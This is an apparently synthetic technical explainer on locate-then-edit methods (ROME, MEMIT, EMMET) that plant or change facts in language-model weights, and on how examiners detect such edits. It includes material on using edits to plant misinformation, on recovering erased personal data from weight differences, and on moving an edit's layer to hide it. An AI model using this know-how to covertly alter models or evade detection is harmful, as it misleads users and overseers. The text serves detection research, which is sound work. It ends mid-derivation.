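# Weight Signatures of Knowledge Edits in Language Models: Low-Rank Updates and Their Detection

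## What a knowledge edit is and what an examiner can compare

A knowledge edit is a small, targeted change to a trained language model that gives it a new answer to one factual question. Developers use these edits to correct outdated facts or remove personal data that the model memorised in training, because retraining a large model to change a few facts costs far too much. The most studied editing methods directly change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. They select particular weight matrices, compute an update with a formula and add it. Researchers call these methods locate-then-edit, and the best known are ROME and MEMIT.

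The same tools let someone plant a falsehood in a model and publish the result under the original's name. Anyone who receives a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) may therefore want to examine it for edits. How much an examiner can find depends on the structure of the update and on what they can compare the checkpoint with.

### Facts as triples

Researchers who study knowledge editing represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, written (s, r, o). One record in CounterFact, a standard collection of test edits, concerns the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The dataset page *counterfact tracing* lists the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the true object French and the false object English. The edit replaces the true object with the false one. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, write such an edit as (s, r, o → o′),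 which here becomes (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French → English).

A triple is narrower than what most people would call a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME, that their edits work in only one direction. A model stores the statement that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark separately from the statement that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits. Similarly, an edit attached to Darrieux's name may not change the model's answer to a question that describes her without naming her.

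### The feed-forward layer as a memory

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, the hidden state, for each one. Every layer adds two contributions to that vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, works on one token at a time:

$$m = W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

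Here x is the normalised hidden state. The up-projection W_up expands it into a longer vector, σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each component, and the down-projection W_down brings the result back to the original length. Much of this research began on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Its hidden state has 1,600 components and the longer vector has 6,400.

Locate-then-edit methods change the down-projection matrix, W. At the last token of the subject, the input to W is the key, k, and the output is the value, v = Wk. If the columns of a matrix K are many such keys and the columns of V are their values, W behaves like a lookup table that satisfies WK ≈ V. For example, W maps the key for "Danielle Darrieux" to a vector from which later layers can read off her properties, including her language. Editing that fact means changing W so that it maps her key to a different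 value.

This picture goes back to work on linear associative memories in the 1970s. Geva and colleagues had already described feed-forward layers as key-value memories in 2021, but they assigned the memories to single neurons. Meng and colleagues treat the matrix as a whole, so one fact may draw on every neuron. An editor built on single neurons leaves very different traces from one built on the whole matrix.

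The evidence for looking at the last subject token comes from an experiment that the ROME paper calls causal tracing. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts, added noise to the subject tokens, and then restored one internal state at a time to its clean value to see how much of the correct prediction it recovered. The noise lowered the probability of the correct object by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single hidden state at layer 15 on the last subject token recovered 8.7 points. Among the components at that token, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. These are averages, and a different token can be decisive for individual names, as "Windows" was for "Windows Media Player".

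### Rank, row space and norms in one small matrix

Suppose, absurdly, that a model's down-projection was the 2-by-2 identity matrix and that an editor added a matrix of ones to it. The edited matrix W′ is then

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. Both rows of the update are (1, 1), so it has rank one and equals a single column times a single row. The rows of W′, (2, 1) and (1, 2), point in different directions, so W′ has rank two, the same as the identity matrix W before the edit. An examiner can therefore see the edit's simple structure in the weight difference, ΔW = W′ − W, but not in the rank of W′ alone.

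A matrix responds only to the part of an input that lies in its row space, which for this update consists of the multiples of (1, 1). The edit adds (2, 2) to the output for the key (1, 1) and nothing to the output for (1, −1). It also adds (1, 1) to the output for (1, 0), which lies halfway between them, although nobody meant to edit that key. Real editors have the same problem in thousands of dimensions, where changing the output for one key also changes the outputs for keys that resemble it.

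A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces at right angles to one another, in order of strength. The strengths are the singular values. For the edited matrix they are 3 and 1:

$$W' = 3\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + 1\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The spectral norm is the largest singular value, 3, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, √(3² + 1²) = √10 ≈ 3.16. The two norms are equal for a rank-one matrix (both are 2 for the update), so comparing them on a weight difference quickly tests whether one direction accounts for all of it.

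The decomposition also shows what an examiner loses by not having the original matrix. The strongest piece of W′ points exactly along the edit, but only 2 of its strength of 3 comes from the edit, and the other 1 comes from the original. Deleting that piece therefore removes some of the original along with the edit, and does not recover the identity matrix. The toy case is also easier than a real one, because the identity matrix is equally strong in every direction, whereas a trained matrix has strong directions of its own that can obscure an edit.

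### Low rank is not sparsity

People often call edits "small", which can mean either low-rank or sparse. A change has low rank if it acts in few directions. It is sparse if it alters few matrices in the model, few rows or columns in a matrix, or few individual entries. A change can have one property without the other. Adding 1 to every entry of a matrix is a rank-one change that isn't sparse, while adding the identity alters only the diagonal but has full rank.

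ROME changes the down-projection matrix of a single layer, so nearly every matrix in the checkpoint stays identical to the original. In GPT-2 XL, the edited matrix has roughly 10 million entries, and the update generally changes all of them. Yet 8,000 numbers are enough to describe the update, because it is the product of a column of 1,600 numbers and a row of 6,400. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which is designed to edit thousands of facts at once. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers, six of them in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, so more matrices differ from the original. The rank of each difference grows with the number of facts.

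An earlier editor, Knowledge Neurons, leaves the other kind of trace, a change that is sparse within the matrix. It scores neurons by how much they contribute to a fact, narrows thousands down to about ten or fewer, and adds scaled word vectors to those neurons' columns in the down-projection (rows, in software that stores the matrix transposed). Because the edit changes at most about ten columns, its rank is also at most about ten. The method did not work well in Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, where the new object was more probable than the old one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model.

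Ordinary fine-tuning can look like editing if an examiner checks only which matrices changed. One baseline in the ROME paper trains a single down-projection by gradient descent until the model gives the desired answer. This would change one matrix, just as ROME does, but the procedure doesn't force the weight difference to have low rank. An examiner who wants to identify the editor has to record its footprint: which matrices changed, by how much, and with what rank or sparsity.

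### Test sets and scores

Nearly all the evidence on edits and their detection comes from two datasets. CounterFact, introduced in the ROME paper, has 21,919 records, each with a *false* object to which the model initially assigns a lower probability than the true one. A typical record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It also includes two rephrasings of the prompt and ten "neighborhood" prompts about other subjects for which the old object is correct, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, whose headquarters should stay in Ankara. zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) consists of questions with *true* answers. One record contains a question about when the Panzer 58 was commissioned (1958) and an unrelated question about a strike in Australia, which is used to check for damage.

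Papers on knowledge editing repeatedly use three scores. Efficacy measures whether the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalization measures whether it also does so for paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity measures whether facts that should not change stay the same. The MEMIT paper illustrates these scores with an edit that turns Michael Jordan into a baseball player. The model should also answer "baseball" when asked what sport he plays professionally, but not when asked about Magic Johnson.

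Researchers use the same metric names for different measurements on zsRE and CounterFact. On zsRE, an edit succeeds if the new object becomes the model's top prediction. On CounterFact, the new object only has to become more probable than the old one, so a third word could still rank above both. Specificity differs even more. A zsRE record tests a randomly chosen fact, which even a clumsy edit will rarely change, while CounterFact tests facts about neighbouring subjects. In the ROME paper's experiments on GPT-2 XL, plain fine-tuning lowered specificity only from 24.2 to 23.2 on zsRE, but from 78.1 to 40.4 on CounterFact, where ROME scored 75.4. A claim that an editor "preserves unrelated knowledge" therefore means little unless we know which unrelated knowledge the researchers tested.

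### What the examiner has in hand

An examiner may want to know whether someone edited the model, where in the weights the edit is, which fact it changed, and what the model answered before. Which of these questions the examiner can answer depends on the available material. In the table, the base model is the checkpoint that the suspect model came from, or is supposed to have come from.

| Material | Edited at all? | Where? | Which fact? | Earlier answer? |
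|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and suspect checkpoint | Yes, by subtraction | The matrices that differ | Subject and relation, given lists of candidates | Query the base model |
| Suspect checkpoint alone | Often, from the structure of its matrices | An estimate of the layer | New object, and an estimate of the relation | Often, by removing the strongest pieces of the matrix |
| A list of facts to query | Only for facts on the list | No | The listed facts that look edited | Sometimes, with extra training |

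An examiner with both checkpoints is in by far the strongest position. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies this case from an attacker's side. Suppose a company edits a model to erase someone's phone number and both versions are public. The number was always somewhere in the original's billions of weights, where finding it was impractical, but an attacker can now use the difference between the versions to find it. The rank of ΔW generally gives the number of edited facts, and its row space, after a correction for the statistics of ordinary keys, gives the directions of the edited subjects. To name a subject, the method compares its direction with keys from a list of candidates, which must already include the right one. It then finds the relation by checking for which candidate prompt the model's uncertainty fell most after the edit.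 Finally, it queries the original model with that subject and relation to get the old object, in this example the phone number.

If the examiner subtracts the wrong release of the base model, or if someone fine-tuned the model as well as editing it, ΔW includes those differences along with the edit. A ΔW of zero shows that the weights are unchanged, but it doesn't rule out an edit, because some editors store new facts in separate modules.

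An examiner who has only the suspect checkpoint has no original weights to subtract from it, and must rely on the edit standing out within the edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues show that it often does. They trained models to output the new object from the edited matrix, without a prompt that mentions the fact, and could often restore the original answer by deleting the matrix's strongest components. Someone planting misinformation would care most about the object, but an object such as "English" doesn't identify the person whose mother tongue was edited, so the examiner still has to find the subject.

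Earlier detection work assumed the third position, in which the examiner has a list of facts to query. Those methods use output probabilities or hidden states to decide, fact by fact, whether the answer looks edited. Youssef and colleagues call the assumption of such a list "highly impractical". They are surely right for a general search, though someone worried about a single politician or product could write a usable list in an afternoon. The harder problem is that unedited models also often give wrong answers. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored 22.2% on CounterFact, which means it already preferred the false object in more than a fifth of the records, so a false answer on its own is weak evidence of editing.

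Queries can sometimes also recover the answer a model gave before an edit. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a prefix of 16 artificial word vectors to place before a question. Across three models and five editors, the prefix restored the original model's top prediction for 80.07% of edited facts not used to train it. Using the prefix requires only the edited model, but training it used the original model's predictions, so an examiner who never had the original could not train it in the same way.

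## How ROME writes one fact as a rank-one update

To change one fact, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) needs a layer to edit, the key that layer uses to look up the subject, and a new value that makes the model output the new object. It then changes the layer's down-projection matrix so that the matrix maps the key to the new value. Meng and colleagues chose the layer once for each model, by averaging over many facts. The other steps take about two seconds per edit on GPT-2 XL with one NVIDIA A6000 graphics card.

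### Choosing a layer by causal tracing

Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's tokens and then restores internal states to see how much of the correct prediction comes back. For a hidden state h and the correct object o, the probability recovered is the indirect effect:

$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{\text{noisy, } h \text{ restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noisy}}(o)$$

The noise needs a standard deviation three times that of the input vectors, because weaker noise barely changes the prediction and leaves little to restore.

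Meng and colleagues found the strong feed-forward effect at the last subject token by restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten consecutive layers. Restoring just one output did almost nothing, so recalled information about a subject apparently accumulates over several layers. The best layers to restore also vary from fact to fact. Under noise, the average probability of the correct object was 8.5%. Restoring the best fixed block of ten layers raised it to 15.0%, while choosing the best block for each prompt raised it to 23.6%.

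A further experiment tested whether the feed-forward layers do the recalling. The researchers froze the feed-forward outputs at a token in their noisy state and then restored hidden states as before. Restoring a higher layer still helped, but restoring a low layer no longer did. Information from the low layer could not pass through working feed-forward layers. Freezing attention produced no such pattern. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and add its remembered properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

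In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits layer 18, counting from 0, which is near the centre of the feed-forward effect. In tests at different layers and tokens, edits carried over to paraphrases best around this layer and at the last subject token. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also conjectures that any middle layer could store any fact equally well, which would make the exact choice somewhat arbitrary.

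### Computing the key and the new value

The key at the last subject token depends on the words before the subject, because attention has already mixed them in. ROME therefore generates short random texts x₁, …, x_N with the model, puts each one before the subject s, and averages the resulting keys:

$$k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The main text of the ROME paper describes 50 such prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while its implementation appendix describes 20, half with 5 tokens and half with 10. The number doesn't seem to matter much. Using 60 instead of 20 left the overall CounterFact score (the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity) at 89.2, and using none lowered it to 86.1.

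To find the new value, v\*, ROME keeps all the weights fixed and optimises a vector. It replaces the chosen layer's feed-forward output at the last subject token with a trial vector z, then adjusts z by gradient descent to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P_z(o' \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

In an edit that changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, the first term falls as the new object o′, Paris, becomes more probable after the editing prompt p. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, to measure how much the model's predictions after the prompt p′, "Space Needle is a", differ from those of the unedited model, and λ scales this term. The search takes at most 20 steps.

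The second term is there because v\* replaces everything the layer returned about the subject, including properties that should stay the same. It doesn't always preserve them. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to attribute the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, the model wrote that Microsoft had used it for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

### Solving for the weight change

ROME now needs a new matrix W′ that maps k to v\* and otherwise behaves as much like W as possible. Let the columns of K be keys from ordinary text and the columns of V the values that belong to them. The problem is least squares with an equality constraint:

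$$\min_{W'} \|W'K - V\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k = v^*$$

The derivation assumes that the original W was already the best unconstrained fit, so that it satisfies the normal equations

$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

To handle the constraint, introduce a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ, with one entry for each component of the value, and form

$$L = \tfrac12\|W'K - V\|_F^2 - \Lambda^\top(W'k - v^*)$$

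Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives

$$W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k^\top$$

Subtracting the equation for W removes V altogether. With the key covariance C = KKᵀ, which is symmetric and which we assume to be invertible, what remains is

$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta W = \Lambda k^\top C^{-1}$$

The constraint fixes Λ. Since W′k must equal v\*, ΔWk must equal v\* − Wk. Multiplying the last expression by k shows that Λ is v\* − Wk divided by the number kᵀC⁻¹k, and therefore

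$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

The assumption about W is an idealisation, because language models are not trained by fitting one matrix to a list of keys and values. The formula is still justified without this assumption. Among all the changes that send k to v\*, this ΔW has the smallest ‖ΔWK‖², the total squared change in the layer's output over the keys in K.

The full set of keys is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 of them. They ran Wikipedia articles through the model and collected the key at every token, for ordinary words as well as names. They could use the average of kkᵀ instead of the sum because a constant factor in C cancels out of the formula. For GPT-2 XL, C is a 6,400 × 6,400 matrix, and the same estimate can be used for every edit at that layer.

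The column factor, v\* − Wk, is the new value, which encodes the new object and the relation, minus the value the layer already returned. The row factor, kᵀC⁻¹, encodes the subject, distorted by the statistics of ordinary keys. Two edits to the same subject at the same layer of the same model should therefore share a row direction, even if one changes a birthplace and the other an employer. Multiplying ΔW by C removes the distortion, and Sun and colleagues use this to recover edited subjects. MEMIT solves a similar least-squares problem for many keys at once.

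The formula also shows what happens to any other key, q:

$$\Delta W q = \frac{k^\top C^{-1} q}{k^\top C^{-1} k}\,(v^* - Wk)$$

The edit shifts the output for every affected key along the same line, and only the size and sign of the shift vary between keys. If kᵀC⁻¹q is zero, the output doesn't change.

### The update in a two-by-two example

Suppose that W is the identity matrix, the subject's key is k = (1, 1) and the new value is v\* = (3, 0). Let

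$$C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This means that, in ordinary text, the first component of a key has four times the mean square of the second. An edit should therefore change the weights less along the direction (1, 0), because changes there disturb the outputs for ordinary text more.

The current value is Wk = (1, 1), so the column factor is (3, 0) − (1, 1) = (2, −1). The row factor is kᵀC⁻¹ = (0.25, 1), and the denominator is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Dividing the row by the denominator gives (0.2, 0.8), and so

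$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4&1.6\\-0.2&-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying ΔW by (1, 1) adds its two columns and gives (2, −1), which is the required change. The edited matrix therefore maps k to (1, 1) + (2, −1) = (3, 0).

The update changes the output for the frequent direction (1, 0) by (0.4, −0.2), a vector of length 0.45. It changes the output for the rare direction (0, 1) by (1.6, −0.8), which is four times as long. The output for the key (4, −1) does not change, because 4 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.

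An editor that ignored C would use kᵀ as the row factor and get

$$\Delta W_{\text{naive}} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The naive edit also turns (1, 1) into (3, 0), but it changes the outputs for both directions by the same amount, a vector of length 1.12. If we weight the squared changes by how active each direction is, the total is 4 × 1.25 + 1.25 = 6.25 for the naive edit and 4 × 0.2 + 3.2 = 4 for ROME's. Yet ROME's ΔW has the larger Frobenius norm, 1.84 against 1.58. Protecting ordinary text can thus require a bigger change to the weights, and an examiner who measures only the size of that change could mistake it for a more harmful edit.

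### Causal tracing is a poor guide to the edited layer

If editors chose their layers by causal tracing, an examiner could perhaps find an edit by tracing the suspected fact and checking the layer with the largest effect. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better at layers where tracing finds more of the fact, as this plan assumes. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, one at a time.

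A larger tracing effect at a layer did not predict a more successful edit there. Success was measured by a rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new object's probability that an edit achieves. At layer 6, the default for GPT-J in these experiments, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

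The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variance probably comes from that one layer. Scores so close to the maximum would also make any benefit from tracing hard to see. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with paraphrases, neighbouring subjects, GPT-2 XL, zsRE and other editors. On different tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance. It added only about 3% even on the task they designed to resemble tracing most closely, in which an edit must make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

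This doesn't make the original tracing results wrong. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with showing the importance of the last subject token, where ROME works better on average. To explain the rest, they propose that information builds up from layer to layer, and that a strong edit at one layer can override what others contribute. This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that many layers could hold a given fact. Both sets of experiments used short English prompts, and Hase and colleagues tested no model larger than the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, so a modern model might behave differently.

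Causal tracing is meant to locate where the model carries a fact, but an edit is in whichever layer the editor chose, so the default settings of editing software are probably a better first guess for an examiner. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies editing to moral judgements, skipped causal tracing and used the default layer in EasyEdit, a widely used library of editing methods. Meng and colleagues number layers from 0 and Hase and colleagues from 1, so an examiner comparing defaults needs to account for the difference. Someone who wants to hide an edit can move it to another layer, apparently with little drawback, so the examiner still has to check every layer.

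If the base model is available, subtracting its weights from the edited model's weights shows which layer was edited. If it isn't, the edited model's weights may still be enough to identify the layer. Youssef and colleagues found that a ROME edit made the rows of the edited matrix far more similar to one another in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, enough to distinguish that layer from the unedited ones, but the same test failed on Llama 3.

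### Why one edit can wreck a model

A single ROME edit can make the whole model collapse. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) defined collapse as a perplexity above 1,000, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. In each of the three models it studied, some single ROME edits from CounterFact caused a collapse. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined these cases more closely. Unedited GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of about 69 on the study's test text. The highest perplexity after any of 1,000 normal edits was 74, compared with 26,085 among the collapse cases.

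Nothing in the derivation predicts this. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, searched the mathematics for a cause, found none, and then discovered that the released code doesn't compute the published formula. It uses the averaged key, k, in some places and the key from the plain prompt without a prefix, k₀, in others:

$$\Delta W_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v^* - Wk_0)\,k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1}k_0}$$

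Yang and colleagues independently traced the collapses to the same mismatch. In the correct formula, the denominator kᵀC⁻¹k is always positive because C⁻¹ is positive definite. With two different keys, the denominator becomes kᵀC⁻¹k₀, which need not be positive and can come arbitrarily close to zero.

We can break the toy example in the same way. Keep k = (1, 1), but suppose that the plain prompt gives k₀ = (1, −0.2). The denominator falls from 1.25 to 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05. The column factor becomes (3, 0) − (1, −0.2) = (2, 0.2), and the code's update is

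$$\Delta W_{\text{code}} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&20\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}10&40\\1&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The edit still succeeds on the plain prompt, since the new matrix maps k₀ to exactly (3, 0). But the update is more than twenty times as large as before, and it now changes the output for (0, 1) by (40, 4). The edit would pass an efficacy test even though it ruins the matrix's output for almost every other input.

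Yang and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for collapse cases and 9.60 for normal ones, while the numerator was only about twice as large in the collapse cases. In GPT-J, the denominator averaged 0.04 for collapse cases and 12.78 for normal ones.

The two keys are usually similar, so most edits do no such damage. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the exceptions had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. The first token in these models can attend only to itself, and its internal vectors are quite unlike those of later tokens. Adding a prefix moves the subject out of the first position, so k and k₀ are far apart. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral avoid this problem because their tokenizers put a special marker before the text. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed too. Llama 2 still collapsed on 21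 of CounterFact's 21,919 records with the marker in place. The subjects in these records all end in a full stop, and the collapses remain unexplained.

Gupta and colleagues' correction, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout, as the published formula requires. They made 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J with each version and measured the norm of each update. With the original code, some edits formed a cluster with abnormally large norms, while the norms under r-ROME were orders of magnitude smaller. The correction also raised the overall CounterFact score on GPT-J from 89.3 to 92.2, but barely changed it on GPT-2 XL (89.4 and 89.2). Another variant, p-ROME, avoids the mismatch by using only the plain key, but it generalised less well to paraphrases than r-ROME on both models.

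An abnormally large rank-one difference therefore suggests that someone used the original code on a subject whose edit breaks the model, but a careful attacker would notice the damage and discard that model. The corrected code doesn't hide ordinary edits, because the row factor is kᵀC⁻¹ in both versions and each ΔW still has rank one.

Using the averaged key everywhere also has a drawback that the overall scores don't show. Yang and colleagues tested the same correction, under the name C-ROME, only on facts that had caused collapses. The models stayed intact, but in GPT-2 XL only 5.19% of the edits worked. This was because the test prompts began with the subject and so produced the plain key, which the edit no longer targeted. When the researchers put a random prefix from the editing stage before each test prompt, efficacy rose to 100%, although only 16.88% of the edits carried over to paraphrases.

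## How MEMIT and other editors spread many facts over several layers

After the United States elections of November 2022, Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to add the newly elected members of Congress and governors to GPT-J, with 100% efficacy and 94% generalization. MEMIT solves for all the facts together, whereas ROME would have needed a separate edit for each result, and its edits interfere with one another. On CounterFact, ROME performed well for up to 10 successive edits but had begun to degrade by 32.

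### Solving for a whole batch

From here on, the columns of K are the keys of the N edited subjects, and the columns of V are their new values. K₀ and V₀ are the keys and values from ordinary text. MEMIT looks for the matrix W′ that minimises

$$\|W'K_0 - V_0\|_F^2 + \|W'K - V\|_F^2$$

The first term preserves old associations and the second adds new ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W'(K_0K_0^\top + KK^\top) = V_0K_0^\top + VK^\top$$

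As in the derivation of ROME, we assume that the original matrix already fits the old keys, so that WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ. Write W′ as W + ΔW and K₀K₀ᵀ as C, then subtract:

$$\Delta W\,(C + KK^\top) = VK^\top - WKK^\top = RK^\top, \qquad R = V - WK$$

Each column of R, the residual, is the change that one fact still needs. The update is therefore

$$\Delta W = RK^\top(C + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

A constant factor in C cancels out of ROME's formula, but in MEMIT it sets the weight of the old keys relative to the new ones. Meng and colleagues multiply the average of kkᵀ used in ROME by a chosen number λ, which is 15,000 for GPT-J. In their tests, a larger λ improved specificity and fluency but lowered efficacy and generalization. The overall score peaked at a λ of around 10,000.

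ROME's constraint is exact, or hard. MEMIT's is soft, because it only penalises the error. For a single fact with residual r, its formula simplifies to

$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,k^\top C^{-1}}{1 + k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

This is ROME's update with 1 added to the denominator, so it has the same row and column directions but is smaller. In the earlier two-by-two example, where kᵀC⁻¹k was 1.25, MEMIT would make 1.25/2.25, or 56%, of the required change. It would send the key (1, 1) to (2.11, 0.44), whereas ROME sends it to (3, 0). If C were ten times as large, MEMIT would make only 11% of the change.

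A similar calculation roughly estimates the shortfall in GPT-J. The average of kᵀC⁻¹k over ordinary keys is the number of components in a key divided by λ, which in GPT-J is 16,384/15,000, or about 1.1. A single layer would therefore make about half of the required change for a typical key. Rare names probably have less typical keys, in which case the edit would get closer to its target.

An edit that only partly reaches its target can still pass CounterFact's test, which only requires the new object to become more probable than the old one. Meng and colleagues found that ROME generalised better than MEMIT when there were few edits, and thought ROME's hard constraint was the likely reason. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) made a fairer comparison by restricting both methods to one layer and one fact at a time. Overall scores were almost the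 same on GPT-2 XL (89.57 for ROME and 89.51 for MEMIT) and identical on GPT-J (92.34). The hard constraint had a visible advantage only on Llama 2, where 96.7% of ROME's edits and 91.7% of MEMIT's carried over to paraphrases.

### Dividing the change between layers

By default, MEMIT edits the down-projections in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J and layers 6 to 10 of the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. For each fact, it first finds a target hidden state z at the last of these layers, L. It adds a vector to the hidden state h at the last subject token and adjusts that vector by gradient descent until the model predicts the new object. On GPT-J, the vector can be at most three quarters as long as h.

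Every layer adds to the hidden state, so any of the edited layers can supply part of the change from h to z. MEMIT works from the lowest layer upwards. At each layer l, it

1. runs the partly edited model to collect the keys at layer l and the current hidden states at layer L;
2. sets each fact's residual to (z − h)/(L − l + 1), which is the remaining change divided by the number of layers left;
3. computes ΔW from the formula above and adds it to the matrix.

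In GPT-J, the divisors are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The first layer should supply a sixth of the change, and the second a fifth of the remaining five sixths, which is also a sixth of the whole. In practice, each layer falls short because the constraint is soft, and the layers in between also react to the edits below them. MEMIT measures h again after editing each layer, so any shortfall is passed on to the layers above, and the last layer has to make up everything still missing.

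The keys need recomputing for a similar reason. Editing layer 3 changes the hidden state at the last subject token, which determines the key at layer 4. An update based on the old key would be fitted to a vector that the edited model no longer produces.

To get keys to compare with a weight difference, an examiner can use the base model at the lowest edited layer, where it produces the same keys that the editor used. At higher layers, the examiner should run the suspect checkpoint instead, because its lower layers already contain the edits that were in place when the editor computed those keys. Sun and colleagues can take their keys from the base model because they examine only the lowest edited layer.

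Meng and colleagues spread the edits because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes were more robust. In their tests on GPT-J, editing more layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity, while editing late layers worked considerably worse. Gupta and colleagues found that the benefit depends on batch size. MEMIT could handle 1,024 facts at once on GPT-2 XL, 4,096 on GPT-J and 256 on Llama 2 while editing only one layer. Spreading larger batches over several layers helped on the two GPT models but not on Llama 2.

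A change to only one matrix therefore doesn't rule out MEMIT. The range of layers also varies between users. For Llama 2, Gupta and colleagues edited layers 4 to 8, while *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used layers 5 to 10 for its LLaMA model.

### How the number of facts limits the rank

The matrix R has N columns, so ΔW can't have a rank above N in any layer. To see what its rows contain, start from the identity

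$$(I + K^\top C^{-1}K)\,K^\top = K^\top C^{-1}(C + KK^\top)$$

Both sides equal Kᵀ + KᵀC⁻¹KKᵀ. Rearranging the identity and substituting it into MEMIT's formula gives the form that Sun and colleagues use:

$$\Delta W = R\,(I + K^\top C^{-1}K)^{-1}K^\top C^{-1}$$

The matrix on the far right has one row, kᵀC⁻¹, for each edited subject. Every row of ΔW is a linear combination of these N rows, which are the row factors ROME would use for the same subjects at that layer. The middle matrix is invertible, so ΔW has rank exactly N if the keys are linearly independent and the residuals are too.

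The rank falls below N if one batch contains two facts about the same subject, such as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue and her birthplace. The MEMIT paper computes keys as ROME does, from random prefixes and the subject alone, so both facts share a key and together contribute only one direction. No matrix can map one key to two values, so the least-squares target is the average of the two. Meng and colleagues removed conflicting requests from their tests, but only those that gave different objects for the same subject and relation.

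In other implementations, words before the subject may also influence the key. The two keys then differ slightly and the rank can be two, although the second direction may be too weak to notice. *EAMET* (2025) attributes failures in mass editing to a broader version of this conflict, a mismatch between how the keys and the residuals are arranged. If two subjects have similar keys but need very different changes, one matrix can't easily produce both changes.

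The size of the matrix also limits the rank of the difference between the edited and original weights. A down-projection has 1,600 rows in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J, so the rank cannot exceed those numbers. After a batch of 10,000 facts on GPT-J, the rank would be at most 4,096 and would no longer indicate the number of edits. Successive smaller batches can also raise the rank to this maximum.

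### EMMET makes the batch constraint exact

Gupta and colleagues extended ROME's hard constraint to batches in an editor called EMMET. It minimises the change for old keys while requiring W′K = V. The Lagrange multipliers from ROME's derivation now form a matrix Λ with one column per fact, which gives

$$\Delta W = \Lambda K^\top C^{-1}$$

The constraint requires ΔWK = R, so Λ = R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ and

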